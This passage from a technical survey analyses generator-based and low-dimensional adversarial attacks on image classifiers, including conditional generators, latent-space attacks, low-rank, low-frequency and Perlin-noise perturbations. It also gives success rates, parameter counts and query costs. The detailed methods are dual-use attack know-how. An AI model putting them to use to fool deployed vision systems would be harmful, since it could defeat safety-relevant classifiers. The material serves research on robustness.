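Both conditional generators come from Han's Multi-target Adversarial Network. In the version with 10.74 million parameters, each label has its own channel, which is filled with ones if that label is the target and zeros otherwise. The network joins these 1,000 channels to the 256 channels of image features, then uses a convolution to reduce them to 256. A 3 × 3 convolution of this size has 2,893,824 weights, which matches the difference in parameter count between this version and a single-target generator. Each further label adds 2,304 weights, compared with 150,528 values for another perturbation. Including these added weights, the conditional generator has fewer parameters than separate perturbations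 from 57 labels upwards.

The version with 8.55 million parameters passes the label through two small fully connected layers, which output a number between 0 and 1 for each of the 256 feature channels. The network then multiplies each channel by its number.

Either conditional generator took 280,000 training steps to cover all 1,000 labels, compared with 120 million for separate generators. Both versions reached more than 98% targeted success on the models they were trained against, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, but transferred much less reliably to other models. The version with added channels, trained on VGG-16, succeeded on 66.81% of attempts against the similar VGG-19 but only 2.48% against ResNet-152. The perturbations were also large. Han allowed a Euclidean size of 10√d, or 3,880 for 224 by 224 images, nearly twice the 2,000 that Poursaeed and colleagues allowed in their Euclidean experiments.

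Sharing one generator between labels does not necessarily weaken it. On CIFAR-10, Han trained single-target and conditional generators for the same number of steps and tested them on the same target. With a ResNet-32 as the training model, the conditional generator's attacks transferred to VGG-16 in 67.69% of cases, against 58.71% for the single-target generator's. Han suggests that competition between labels pushes the generator towards features that work on more models. However, this test had only ten labels.

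*GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also found no loss from sharing one generator across target labels. The generator adds the label after its residual blocks, and a label of all zeros specifies an untargeted attack. On handwritten digits, the shared generator reached 11.6% to 13.3% success across five target labels, while five separate generators reached 11.5% to 12.5%. Both results are weak, even though each pixel value could change by a fifth of its range. Mao and colleagues tested only 32 by 32 images and gave no parameter count.

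In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) found that transfer success tended to fall as they gave one generator more labels, which became a problem with hundreds of labels. They attribute the fall to the generator's limited capacity, so they divide ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 20 groups of 50 and train a generator for each group.

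The choice of labels within a group also matters, because similar labels interfere with one another, which makes training less effective and reduces transfer. Yang and colleagues measure the similarity of labels by comparing their weight vectors in the last layer of the surrogate classifier. They then use a sampling method to put dissimilar labels in each group.

Their experiments used either eight target labels or all 1,000. With eight labels and a budget of 16, one conditional generator averaged 51.1% targeted success on six models that it had not been trained against. Eight separate generators from an earlier method, CD-AP, averaged 45.1%. The methods also limit and smooth the perturbation differently, so the gain may not come from sharing one generator across labels. With all 1,000 labels, the 20 generators averaged 29.1% on the same six models. The two tests used different targets, so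 the drop from 51.1% does not directly measure the effect of adding labels.

Splitting the labels among several generators loses most of the saving in parameters. Yang and colleagues' generators use the common residual design, so 20 of them have at least 157 million weights. At 224 by 224 pixels, 1,000 universal perturbations would contain slightly fewer numbers, 150.5 million. At 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for their surrogate, Inception-v3, the perturbations would contain 268.2 million numbers. The 20 generators are then about 40% smaller in total, but a single conditional generator would be more than 95% smaller.

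A generator based on BigGAN, which starts from random numbers instead of an image, is the design that needs the most changes to produce larger images. It also did badly with many targets, performing very weakly even on the model used to train it. Training the usual generator on random noise instead of photographs gave similarly poor results.

Later work changed how the generator receives the label. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a class number alone carries no information about what the class looks like. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn the phrase "a photo of a [class name]" into 512 numbers. A small network reduces these to 16, which the generator combines with the image features at several stages. The original 512 numbers also enter the generator's later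 layers through cross-attention, which uses the text to adjust the image features.

In this design, the size of the generator doesn't depend on the number of labels. The attacker can compute the numbers that represent each label's text in advance and store 512 per label, or 512,000 for all of ImageNet. Fang and colleagues report a 21.46% improvement in success over earlier conditional generators when moving from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121. They also fine-tune the generator for one label at a time, masking random patches of the perturbation to prevent overfitting. The fine-tuned versions beat earlier single-target generators, but each label needs its own copy of the weights.

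*Dual-Flow* (2025) uses the same kind of text input with a pretrained diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps. The number of labels again doesn't affect the network's size, but the attacker also has to store the diffusion model.

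## Why train millions of weights to produce 150,528 numbers?

A generator's extra weights can change which perturbation the optimiser finds. If the generator's input varies, they also let one network produce many perturbations.

### A fixed input gives one perturbation

When the input is fixed, as in the universal attacks of Poursaeed and colleagues, a generator's output depends only on its weights. The weights are then a reparameterisation of the output image, meaning another set of numbers that describes it. The attacker needs to keep only the image.

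Optimising pixels directly can reach any perturbation that such a generator can output, because each value can be set to anything within the budget. The highest loss it can reach on the training images is therefore at least as high as the generator's. If the generator finds a stronger perturbation on those images, the pixel optimiser must have stopped at a worse solution. On new images, the generator could also do better by overfitting less. Zhang and colleagues argue that updating the perturbation directly removes the need for a generator and can work better.

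### How a step on the weights moves the perturbation

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and η the step size. A plain gradient step on the pixels changes the perturbation by ηg. For a generator, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output value i changes as weight j increases. One training step then works as follows:

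1. The chain rule gives the gradient for the weights, Jᵀg.
2. The optimiser changes the weights by ηJᵀg.
3. If the step is small, the output changes by J times the change in the weights, which is ηJJᵀg.

The generator therefore replaces the pixel gradient g with JJᵀg. This matrix has 150,528 rows and columns however many weights the generator has.

Suppose an attacker perturbs two neighbouring pixels by training two numbers, a and b, where the pixel changes are δ₁ = 3a + b and δ₂ = 3a − b. Only brightening the first pixel raises the loss, so g = (1, 0). With η = 0.1, a step on the pixels themselves brightens the first by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. A step on a and b raises them by 0.3 and 0.1, which brightens the first pixel by 1.0 and the second by 0.8, even though brightening the second doesn't help the attack. Both methods train two numbers, so the difference comes from how those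 numbers map to pixels.

In general, JJᵀ has characteristic patterns (its eigenvectors), each with a non-negative strength σ². Multiplying the gradient by JJᵀ scales the part along each pattern by that pattern's strength. In the example, the strength is 18 for brightening both pixels equally and 2 for brightening one while darkening the other. A small enough step never lowers the loss, to first order, but it moves furthest along the strong patterns. For a pixel-optimised attack, J is the identity matrix, so every pattern has strength 1.

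Real attacks differ from this derivation. J changes as the weights change. Adam, the usual optimiser for generators, rescales the step for each weight, which puts another matrix between J and Jᵀ. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of g, so comparing it with a generator trained by Adam changes the step rule as well as the parameterisation.

The same algebra shows that some weights add no preference among patterns. In the network of Hayes and Danezis, the last layer computes each output value from the same 1,024 numbers, h, using separate weights for each value. With a fixed input, and before scaling, this layer contributes ‖h‖² times the identity matrix to JJᵀ, or ‖h‖² + 1 times if the layer has biases. A plain gradient step on this layer, which holds about 98% of the network's weights, is therefore a pixel step of a different length. Any preference must come from the earlier layers,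 which can move the output in at most 1,024 independent directions at each step.

### The deep image prior

Convolutional layers share weights between pixels, so they can favour some patterns over others. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) demonstrated this with untrained networks. They gave a network of about two million weights a fixed noise input and adjusted the weights until its output matched a single target image. The network fitted a photograph, with or without added noise, much faster than it fitted pure noise or the same photograph with its pixels scrambled. Given enough steps, it could reproduce almost any image.

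Stopping training early gives a cleaner picture than the target. When Ulyanov and colleagues fitted a network to a heavily compressed photograph, the output after 2,400 steps showed most of the picture without the blocky compression marks. By 50,000 steps, the network had reproduced the marks too.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, explained this using the strengths σ². If J stays constant and the loss is the squared distance to a target image, the fraction of each pattern still missing after τ steps is

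(1 − ησ²)^τ

After 50 steps, only 0.5% of a pattern with ησ² = 0.1 is missing, compared with 95% of one with ησ² = 0.001. For a very wide two-layer generator, it has been proved that the patterns are close to sine and cosine waves and that, with common filters, their strength falls quickly as the waves get finer. The generator therefore fits smooth patterns first.

The preference for smooth perturbations doesn't carry over to every attack generator. It depends on fixed filters, such as the interpolation that many networks use to enlarge an image. When Heckel and Soltanolkotabi let the network learn all its filters, it fitted a photograph only slightly faster than noise, and the difference disappeared as they made the network much larger. *NAG* enlarges its output with learned deconvolution filters, so by their result it should favour smooth perturbations only a little. Long training also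 weakens the preference, because the network eventually fits the weak patterns too.

*Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2019) uses this kind of network for attacks. The method trains a new network for each image, starting from random weights and using a fixed noise input. The loss is low when the output stays close to the original image but is classified with a wrong label chosen in advance. The network never receives the image as input, so it has no more information than a pixel-optimised attack.

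Against the classifier VGG-19, 97% of the network's adversarial images still worked after a rotation of up to 0.1 degrees, compared with 37% for the pixel-optimised attack by Carlini and Wagner. However, people judged the network's images more visibly altered than Carlini and Wagner's in 78% of comparisons. A pixel-optimised attack with a large budget survived the rotation in 99% of cases, but people found its images more altered than the network's in 76% of comparisons. The network may therefore offer a better trade-off between robustness and visibility than the large-budget attack, but the experiment doesn't compare the methods at equal perturbation size.

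Gittings and colleagues also trained adversarial patches, each of which covers part of an image and has to work on many different images. These performed about as well as patches whose pixels Brown and colleagues had optimised directly, so the network's bias towards certain patterns gave no clear advantage here.

### A random input gives a family of perturbations

If the generator's input is a random vector that changes during training, the weights describe a family of universal perturbations. Hayes and Danezis measured the variety in this family by comparing the perturbations from two different random vectors as training went on, using the structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1, and the mean squared difference between pixel values. The similarity rose from a low value but never passed 0.8, while the squared difference kept growing. The perturbations therefore shared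 much of their structure without becoming identical.

On CIFAR-10, training a generator to produce a family of perturbations instead of one changed the error rate by at most one percentage point. With changing inputs, the generator caused errors on 66.6% of images for VGG-19, 85.1% for ResNet-101 and 75.0% for DenseNet. With a fixed input, the rates were 66.1%, 85.9% and 76.0%.

*NAG* uses a diversity loss to train its generator to produce varied perturbations. Each training step adds two different perturbations to the same image, and the loss encourages a larger cosine distance between the classifier's two sets of label probabilities. This rewards perturbations that affect the classifier differently, even if they look alike.

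*NAG* measures the variety of its perturbations indirectly, by counting how many labels make up 95% of the classifier's predictions on perturbed images. For the classifier VGG-F, the count was 257, compared with 173 for the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The measure is indirect because the 257 comes from label counts averaged over ten perturbations, and a single perturbation can also spread its errors over many labels.

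A second test generated perturbations from ten points along the line between two random vectors. The patterns changed smoothly, and each fooled ResNet-152 on 87.2% to 88.2% of images. The generator had therefore learned a continuous range of working perturbations. But because it takes only ten input numbers, this range has at most ten dimensions, within a space of 150,528 dimensions.

Storing a generator takes less space than storing the perturbations themselves only if the attacker wants more than about 75 perturbations with the unofficial version of *NAG*'s generator, or more than 1,043 with Hayes and Danezis's. An attacker could also optimise a set of perturbations directly with the same diversity loss, which would show how much of the variety depends on the generator.

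### The image as input gives a function

A generator that takes the image as input can output a different perturbation for each image. Suppose one image changes label only when a certain pixel gets brighter, and another only when the same pixel gets darker. A single stored perturbation can fool the classifier on only one of them, but the generator can fool it on both.

Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators that produce one universal perturbation and generators that produce a separate perturbation for each image. In targeted attacks on the classifier Inception-v3 with a perturbation budget of 10, the universal perturbation for the label "knot" succeeded on 63.6% of images, while the per-image perturbations succeeded on 95.0%. For "teapot", the rates were 62.2% and 90.6%.

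The untargeted results were less consistent. Giving the generator the image as input raised the fooling rate on VGG-19 from 80.1% to 84.1% but lowered it on VGG-16 from 83.7% to 80.8%. On Inception-v3 the rate rose from 82.7% to 98.3%, although the 82.7% comes from training with a different loss.

The fall on VGG-16 is possible because a convolutional generator that takes the image as input can't reproduce every universal perturbation. The six-block design applies the same filters everywhere and shrinks the image by a factor of four. If its output didn't depend on the image, it would repeat every four pixels, except near the edges. A fixed noise input removes this limit because the noise varies across positions.

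### Optimising the input of a frozen generative model

An attacker can also leave a generator's weights alone and optimise only its input. *Latent Transfer Attack*, published in March 2026, does this with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a short latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. For each image, the attack works as follows:

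1. Encode the image at 256 by 256 pixels.
2. Decode the current code, and run the surrogate on four randomly resized and cropped copies of the result.
3. Use Adam to change the code so that the surrogate's loss rises, with a penalty for pixel changes above 16.
4. Every ten steps, smooth the change made to the code.
5. Stop after 150 steps and decode the final image.

Stable Diffusion's encoder divides the width and height by eight and keeps four channels, so a 256 × 256 RGB image with 196,608 pixel values becomes a code of 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers. The frozen autoencoder has about 83.7 million weights, 49.5 million of them in the decoder. The attack's parameter count therefore depends on whether it includes only the code or also the frozen weights.

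| Numbers included, for one image | Latent attack | Pixel-optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters only | 4,096 | 196,608 |
| With the frozen autoencoder | 83.7 million | 196,608 |
| With the frozen surrogate (ResNet-50) as well | 109.2 million | 25.8 million |

The latent attack trains one forty-eighth as many numbers, but it relies on the weights of an autoencoder that someone else has already trained on a large collection of images. An attacker with only one image doesn't need to store the autoencoder and can delete it after decoding the result. For about 260 images or more, the saved codes and the decoder together contain fewer numbers than a separate pixel perturbation for each image would.

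*Latent Transfer Attack* reports a higher average success rate than seven other transfer attacks across nine classifiers, including the surrogate. It averaged 89.9% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, against 83.4% for the best of the others. The corresponding figures were 92.4% and 90.6% with ResNet-152, and 98.4% and 79.3% with VGG-16. Its perturbations were also smoother than those of the pixel-optimised attacks, as expected from the JJᵀ argument if the decoder's strongest patterns are smooth.

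The attacks weren't compared at equal perturbation budgets, because the limit of 16 is only a penalty. The reported image quality implies a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 20 per pixel value with ResNet-50 and 29 with VGG-16, which a hard limit of 16 would rule out. For the best competing attack with ResNet-50, the figure was about 12. Average success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% for limits from 4 to 32, so the penalty did little to restrict the attack. Some of the advantage may therefore come from larger perturbations.

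### Is it the bias or the image?

A generator that beats a universal pixel-optimised perturbation might do so because of the bias from JJᵀ or because it takes the image as input. Weng and colleagues match the losses, images, optimiser and number of passes through the data, but their generator takes the image as input, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Poursaeed and colleagues' experiments on street scenes come closer, because they also include a generator that takes each image as input. The table compares this generator with their fixed-input generator and Metzen and colleagues' pixel-optimised attack, by the share of pixels that received the attacker's chosen label.

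| Budget | Pixels optimised directly | Generator, fixed input | Generator, image as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Giving the generator the image added 7.5 points at the smallest budget and 4.2 at the middle one, while pixels and the fixed-input generator differed by about one point. Most of the advantage on this task therefore came from the image, not the bias. This evidence covers only one white-box targeted task, and the pixel-optimised results come from a different research group with its own training procedure. The bias could matter more for transfer or for surviving changes such as rotation.

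A cleaner experiment would train four attacks with the same loss, budget, training images and number of gradient computations, and tune the step size for each:

- **Pixels:** optimise one universal perturbation directly.
- **Fixed input:** train a generator on one fixed noise pattern.
- **Wrong image:** train the same generator with images as input, but add each output to a different, randomly chosen image.
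- **Right image:** train it the same way, but add each output to the image it came from.

The gap between the first two attacks would measure the effect of the parameterisation. The gap between the last two would measure how much having the right image helps, because both use the same network and the same kind of input. If the bias explains the generator's advantage, the first gap should be large and the second small.

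A fifth attack could optimise the pixels but multiply each gradient by JJᵀ from an untrained generator. If it did as well as the fixed-input generator, the attacker could get the benefit of the bias while training only 150,528 numbers.

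## How few numbers does an effective perturbation need?

Even a pixel-optimised attack adjusts more numbers than it needs to. Attackers have fooled undefended classifiers by choosing a few thousand numbers instead of 150,528, and in one case by choosing only four. Choosing fewer numbers usually requires a larger perturbation or lowers the success rate.

### Restricting the attack to a subspace

The simplest way to use fewer numbers is to let the attack change only k of the image's d values, chosen at random. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* reports a test of this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using projected gradient descent against a ResNet-50 classifier. The attack's success rate dropped significantly only when k fell below about 10% of d, or about 15,000 values.

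The first-order argument about image size also explains this result. When an attack can change only k values, the loss rises in proportion to ε × k, so success should depend on that product. In the experiment, the success curves for different k nearly coincided once the researchers multiplied the budget by k/d. An attack with a budget of 10 on a random tenth of the values should do about as well as one with a budget of 1 on all of them, and a budget of 1 is often enough against an undefended classifier.

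Restricting the attacker to k of the d values weakens the attack less when the limit is on Euclidean size, because the attacker can use the whole allowance on those k values. The relevant product is then ε√(k/d). *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a result for linear classifiers when the perturbation must lie in a random m-dimensional subspace, which makes it a weighted sum of m random patterns. The smallest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as large as it would be without the restriction. If m is 1% of d, it is about ten times as large.

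An attacker can do better by choosing the subspace. Let α be the fraction of the gradient's length inside it. If the classifier is close to linear near the image, the smallest perturbation within the subspace is 1/α times as large as the smallest one overall. A random subspace has α of about √(m/d), which gives the result above. A subspace perpendicular to the gradient has α = 0, and no perturbation within it helps. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) gives lower bounds on the fooling rate of classifiers with two labels, which depend on α and on how far images lie from the decision boundary. If the gradients for different images share a few common directions, a subspace built from those directions can have a large α and very few dimensions.

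### Low-frequency perturbations

Smooth patterns make a good subspace for photographs, and the attacker doesn't need a model to find them. The discrete cosine transform rewrites each 224 by 224 colour channel as a weighted sum of 50,176 fixed wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. An attacker who keeps only the 28 lowest frequencies in each direction has 28 × 28 = 784 weights per channel, or 2,352 for the whole image.

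Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) optimised these weights directly in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. At each step they computed the pixel gradient, transformed it into wave patterns and dropped the high frequencies. In the matrix JJᵀ, the patterns they kept have strength 1 and the rest have strength 0, whereas a generator's strengths fall off gradually.

They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. The next table converts their errors into a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column gives the growth that √(d/m) predicts for a random subspace of the same size.

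| Numbers optimised | Success | Typical change | Growth in size | Growth predicted for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 | – | – |
| 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 | 1.6 times | 8 times |
| 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 | 2.4 times | 16 times |
| 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 | 2.4 times | 32 times |

With one sixty-fourth of the numbers, the attack succeeded on every image, and its perturbations were about 1.6 times as large, compared with the eight times expected in a random subspace. If the linear approximation holds, the low-frequency part of the gradient has about 63% of the full gradient's length. The increase in perturbation size with 147 numbers means little because the attack failed on 44% of the images.

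Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether the benefit comes from the low frequencies or from having fewer numbers to search. They compared four attacks that kept the same number of wave patterns, taken from the lowest, middle or highest frequencies or selected at random. For images of 299 × 299 pixels, one setting kept 128 × 128 patterns per channel, about 18% of the total. The low-frequency attack was the strongest of the four in every setting they plotted, so the smaller count alone does not explain the benefit.

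Sharma and colleagues also found that the low-frequency attack was weaker than the unrestricted one against NASNet, an undefended classifier, when both had full access to the model. When each pixel value could change by at most 16, people could see the smooth, low-frequency perturbations, but the unrestricted ones remained hard to see. The advantage of low frequencies disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose 32 by 32 images have a much narrower range of frequencies.

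*GSBA$^K$* (2025) still uses the technique, sampling its random noise from the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction. That leaves 9,408 numbers for a 224 by 224 image, or 6.25% of the total.

### Low-rank perturbations

In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) write each colour channel of the perturbation as the product of two thin matrices, U with 224 rows and r columns, and V with r rows and 224 columns, where r is the rank. At rank 1, every row of the channel is a multiple of one pattern of 224 values, and at rank r, every row is a weighted sum of r such patterns. LoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models efficiently, uses the same kind of product for changes to a model's weights.

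The three channels together need

3 × (224r + 224r) = 1,344r numbers

A perturbation of rank 22, about 10% of the maximum of 224, takes 29,568 numbers, or about a fifth of the number of pixel values. At rank 112, half the maximum, it takes 150,528, the same as the number of pixel values, so there is no saving.

The attack works much like projected gradient descent:

1. Multiply U by V in each channel and scale the result to the allowed Euclidean size.
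2. Add it to the image, clip the pixels to their valid range and run the classifier.
3. Compute the gradients for U and V. If G is the pixel gradient for a channel, these are GVᵀ and UᵀG, apart from the effect of the scaling.
4. Scale each gradient to a standard length, add it to its matrix and repeat.

Savostianova and colleagues ran ten attack steps on each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the share of images whose predicted label stayed the same, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The table gives their results for an undefended ResNet-50 and for an adversarially trained classifier by Wong and colleagues. The low-rank attack used random starting values.

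| Attack | Numbers | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 150,528 | 0.3% | 30.4% |
| Rank 22, same Euclidean size | 29,568 | 1.7% | 35.5% |
| Rank 112, same Euclidean size | 150,528 | 0.6% | 34.2% |
| Rank 22, same nuclear norm | 29,568 | 0.1% | 14.6% |

At equal Euclidean size, the low-rank attack is slightly weaker than the pixel attack on the undefended model and about five percentage points weaker on the robust one. Most of that gap remains at rank 112, where both attacks adjust the same number of values. Writing the perturbation as a product of two matrices therefore seems to make the search harder, at least over ten steps. The rank-22 result on the robust model improved to 34.7% when the low-rank attack started from a one-step pixel attack on the same model, reduced to rank 22, but this requires computing a full pixel perturbation first.

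The low-rank attack did slightly better than the pixel attack in a few cases on CIFAR-10. On the undefended model, 1.5% of images kept their labels under the rank-10 attack, compared with 1.8% under the pixel attack. The rank-10 attack started from a one-step pixel attack and used 1,920 numbers instead of 3,072.

All these perturbations were very small. The Euclidean limit for ImageNet corresponds to a typical change of 0.16 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, and the pixel attack still changed 99.7% of the undefended model's predictions. Guo and colleagues' unrestricted perturbations were about eight times as large, which is probably well above the smallest size that would work. If so, their comparison understates how much restricting an attack to low frequencies weakens it.

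### Why equal nuclear norm favours low rank

The low-rank attack appears clearly better in the last row of the table because size is measured differently there. Any matrix can be split into rank-one patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The Euclidean size is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values themselves, which Savostianova and colleagues average over the three channels.

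Suppose a pixel-optimised perturbation has 200 singular values of 1 in a channel. Its nuclear norm is 200 and its Euclidean size is √200, or about 14. A perturbation with 20 singular values of 10 has the same nuclear norm, but its Euclidean size is √2,000, or about 45. Matching the two by nuclear norm therefore allows the low-rank perturbation to be more than three times as large in pixel space.

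The real singular values are not all equal, so the actual increase is probably smaller. The increase also explains why the lowest ranks did best in this comparison. On the robust model, 14.6% of labels survived at rank 22 and 20.8% at rank 112. At equal Euclidean size, the order was reversed.

Savostianova and colleagues judged both kinds of perturbation equally imperceptible in CIFAR-10 examples, which supports using the nuclear norm as a limit. They did not test this with a panel of viewers. An evaluator who limits the Euclidean size should count the nuclear-norm result as an attack with a larger budget.

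These experiments also do not cover the per-pixel limit that most universal attacks use. Under that limit, projected gradient descent uses the sign of the gradient, which tends to push many values to the maximum allowed. A low-rank product is less able to match this pattern, so its results at equal Euclidean size may not hold under a per-pixel limit.

### Are adversarial perturbations naturally low-rank?

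Liu, Shi and colleagues argued in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (April 2026) that adversarial perturbations are low-rank by nature, and offered measurements and a proof.

They attacked 1,000 images per setting and compared each image's singular values before and after. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. The pattern held for both projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and for both convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

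A perturbation can have full rank and hardly change an image's singular values. Take a two-by-two image with 10 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and add 1 to each of the two zeros. This perturbation has full rank, since both its singular values are 1, but the image's singular values change only from 10 to 10.19 and from 5 to 4.81. For a small perturbation to a 224 by 224 channel, the changes in singular values depend on only 224 combinations of the perturbation's 50,176 values, so they are weak evidence of its rank.

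In a second, more direct measurement, Liu and colleagues took perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack and rebuilt them from the largest 20% of their singular values. The median Euclidean size rose from 2.27 to 2.44, or about 7%. Dropping singular values can only shrink a perturbation, so they presumably enlarged the rebuilt ones until they worked again. Storing 45 of the 224 singular values with their patterns as two thin matrices takes 60,480 numbers, about 40% of the pixel count. This suggests that an effective perturbation can be stored in moderately fewer numbers if it is made slightly larger.

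The proof starts from the matrix of gradients J, which here has one row for each class and one column for each pixel value. Each row gives the rate at which that class's score changes with each pixel value. The proof treats the classifier as linear near the image. The smallest perturbation that makes a wrong class k overtake the correct class y is then the difference between row k and row y, scaled by a constant. The gradient of the loss is also a weighted sum of the rows. With C classes, all these vectors lie in a subspace of at most C dimensions, far fewer than the 150,528 dimensions of the pixel space.

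This bounds the number of directions available at one point, but not the rank of the perturbation as a matrix, which must be low for the two thin matrices to represent it. A pattern with ones along the diagonal of a 224 by 224 channel and zeros elsewhere spans a single dimension but has rank 224. Any row of J could also have high rank when reshaped into an image, so the conclusion would not follow even for a classifier with two classes.

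With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the argument would fail even under the much stronger assumption that every row of J had rank 1 in each channel. That assumption would only limit a weighted sum of the 1,000 rows to rank 1,000 in each channel, and a 224 by 224 matrix cannot have rank above 224 anyway.

The proof has two further gaps:

- **J changes:** Each step of an attack moves to a new point with a new J, and each image has its own. The steps can leave the first subspace, and different images need not share one.
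- **Signs:** Under a limit on each pixel value, projected gradient descent moves by the sign of the gradient. The signs of a weighted sum of rows are usually not themselves a weighted sum of those rows.

Liu and colleagues argue from the proof that adversarial training could save memory by storing perturbations as thin matrices. This may work, but the evidence for it comes from measurements, such as the rebuilt perturbations and the tests by Savostianova and colleagues, rather than from the proof.

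### Universal perturbations from 100 directions, or four settings

A universal perturbation must work on many images at once, so it needs directions that their gradients share. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for these in CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For each image in a set, they computed the smallest label-changing perturbation, which points straight at the nearest decision boundary. They scaled these perturbations to equal length and stacked them as the columns of a matrix. Its singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix of random directions, so a small number of directions described most of the perturbations.

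They then drew a random vector with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 from the span of the top 100 directions and added it to new images. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for random noise of the same norm and 85% for their optimised universal perturbation.

The 38% comes from choosing the 100 weights at random, and the 85% from searching over every pixel value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not optimise the 100 weights, so their result shows that the subspace is unusually vulnerable but not how strong a 100-number attack could be.

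Procedural noise needs far fewer numbers. Graphics programmers use it to draw textures such as marble or clouds from a short formula. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co et al., 2018) used two types as universal perturbations, each with four parameters. Perlin noise places random gradients on a grid and interpolates between them. Its parameters are the horizontal and vertical wavelengths, the number of layers of detail, and the frequency of a sine function that turns the result into sharp bands. Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch over the image, and its parameters set the stripes' width, wavelength, orientation and variety of directions.

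Co and colleagues drew 1,000 random settings of each type and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16. Against the classifier Inception-v3, which already mislabelled 22.3% of the unaltered photographs, the error rates were:

| Perturbation | Median setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise at the full budget | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor noise | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin noise | 57.7% | 73.2% |

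The four parameters of Perlin noise are enough for a strong universal attack, but not for one that matches a full search. Half of the random Perlin settings caused errors on more than 57% of photographs, without using any gradients. One Perlin pattern produced error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19 and 77.4% on ResNet-50, but 45.9% on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. The universal generator of Poursaeed and colleagues reached a fooling rate of 82.7% on Inception-v3 with a smaller perturbation budget of 10.

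Tuning the four parameters also takes very little data. Co and colleagues tuned Perlin noise on 50 photographs using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results to choose which parameter values to try next. The tuned noise caused errors on 71.4% of the 5,000 test photographs, and tuning on 500 photographs raised this only to 72.9%.

### Savings in storage

The number of values an attacker chooses can be much smaller than the amount of information needed to rebuild the perturbation. The next table gives both for a 224 by 224 image.

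| Method | Numbers chosen | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 150,528 | nothing |
| Two thin matrices per channel, rank 22 | 29,568 | nothing |
| Low frequencies, 28 by 28 | 2,352 | the formula for the cosine patterns |
| 100 shared directions | 100 | 15.1 million values describing the directions |
| Perlin noise | 4 | the noise program and its fixed random tables |

The 100 shared directions save space only if the attacker stores more than 100 perturbations. Perturbations made from low frequencies or procedural noise save space even if the attacker stores only one, because a short program generates their patterns. Description length includes the size of that program, which a count of chosen numbers leaves out.

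Savostianova and colleagues measured the storage saving on CIFAR-10. A set of pixel perturbations took 12,002 kilobytes, and the low-rank version at 10% of the maximum rank took 2,254. At 50% it took 12,002 again, as the formula predicts. These sizes correspond to 1,000 perturbations at four bytes per number, although the paper reports using 5,000 images.

The storage saving depends on the number format. At four bytes per number, the rank-22 matrices need 118,272 bytes, only 21% less than a pixel perturbation rounded to one byte per value. Matrices above rank 28 take more space than the rounded pixels. Rounding the matrices too would restore much of the saving but might weaken the attack.

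An attack must also hold the outputs of the classifier's layers in memory while it runs, and these take the same space however the attacker represents the perturbation.

### Savings in search

Using fewer numbers helps most when the attacker can't compute gradients and has to learn by querying the target model. Each query gives information about only one direction, so searching a smaller set of useful directions takes fewer queries.

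Guo and colleagues changed two existing attacks to draw their random noise from low frequencies. The first, the boundary attack, starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve the error. With low-frequency noise, it needed a median of about 1,000 queries on ImageNet, a quarter as many as before. The second attack estimates the gradient from the model's scores on noisy copies of the image, and the change halved the number of queries it needed.

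Perlin noise cut the number much further, to four parameters, which Co and colleagues tuned separately for each image against Inception-v3. With at most 100 queries per image, they succeeded on 91.6% of the images, using an average of seven queries per success. Raising the limit to 1,000 increased success only to 92.8%, and they suggest that the limited range of patterns prevents a higher rate. A competing attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which searches a much larger space, succeeded on 73.6% with a limit of 1,000 queries and on 96.9% with a limit of 10,000, where it used 888 queries on average.

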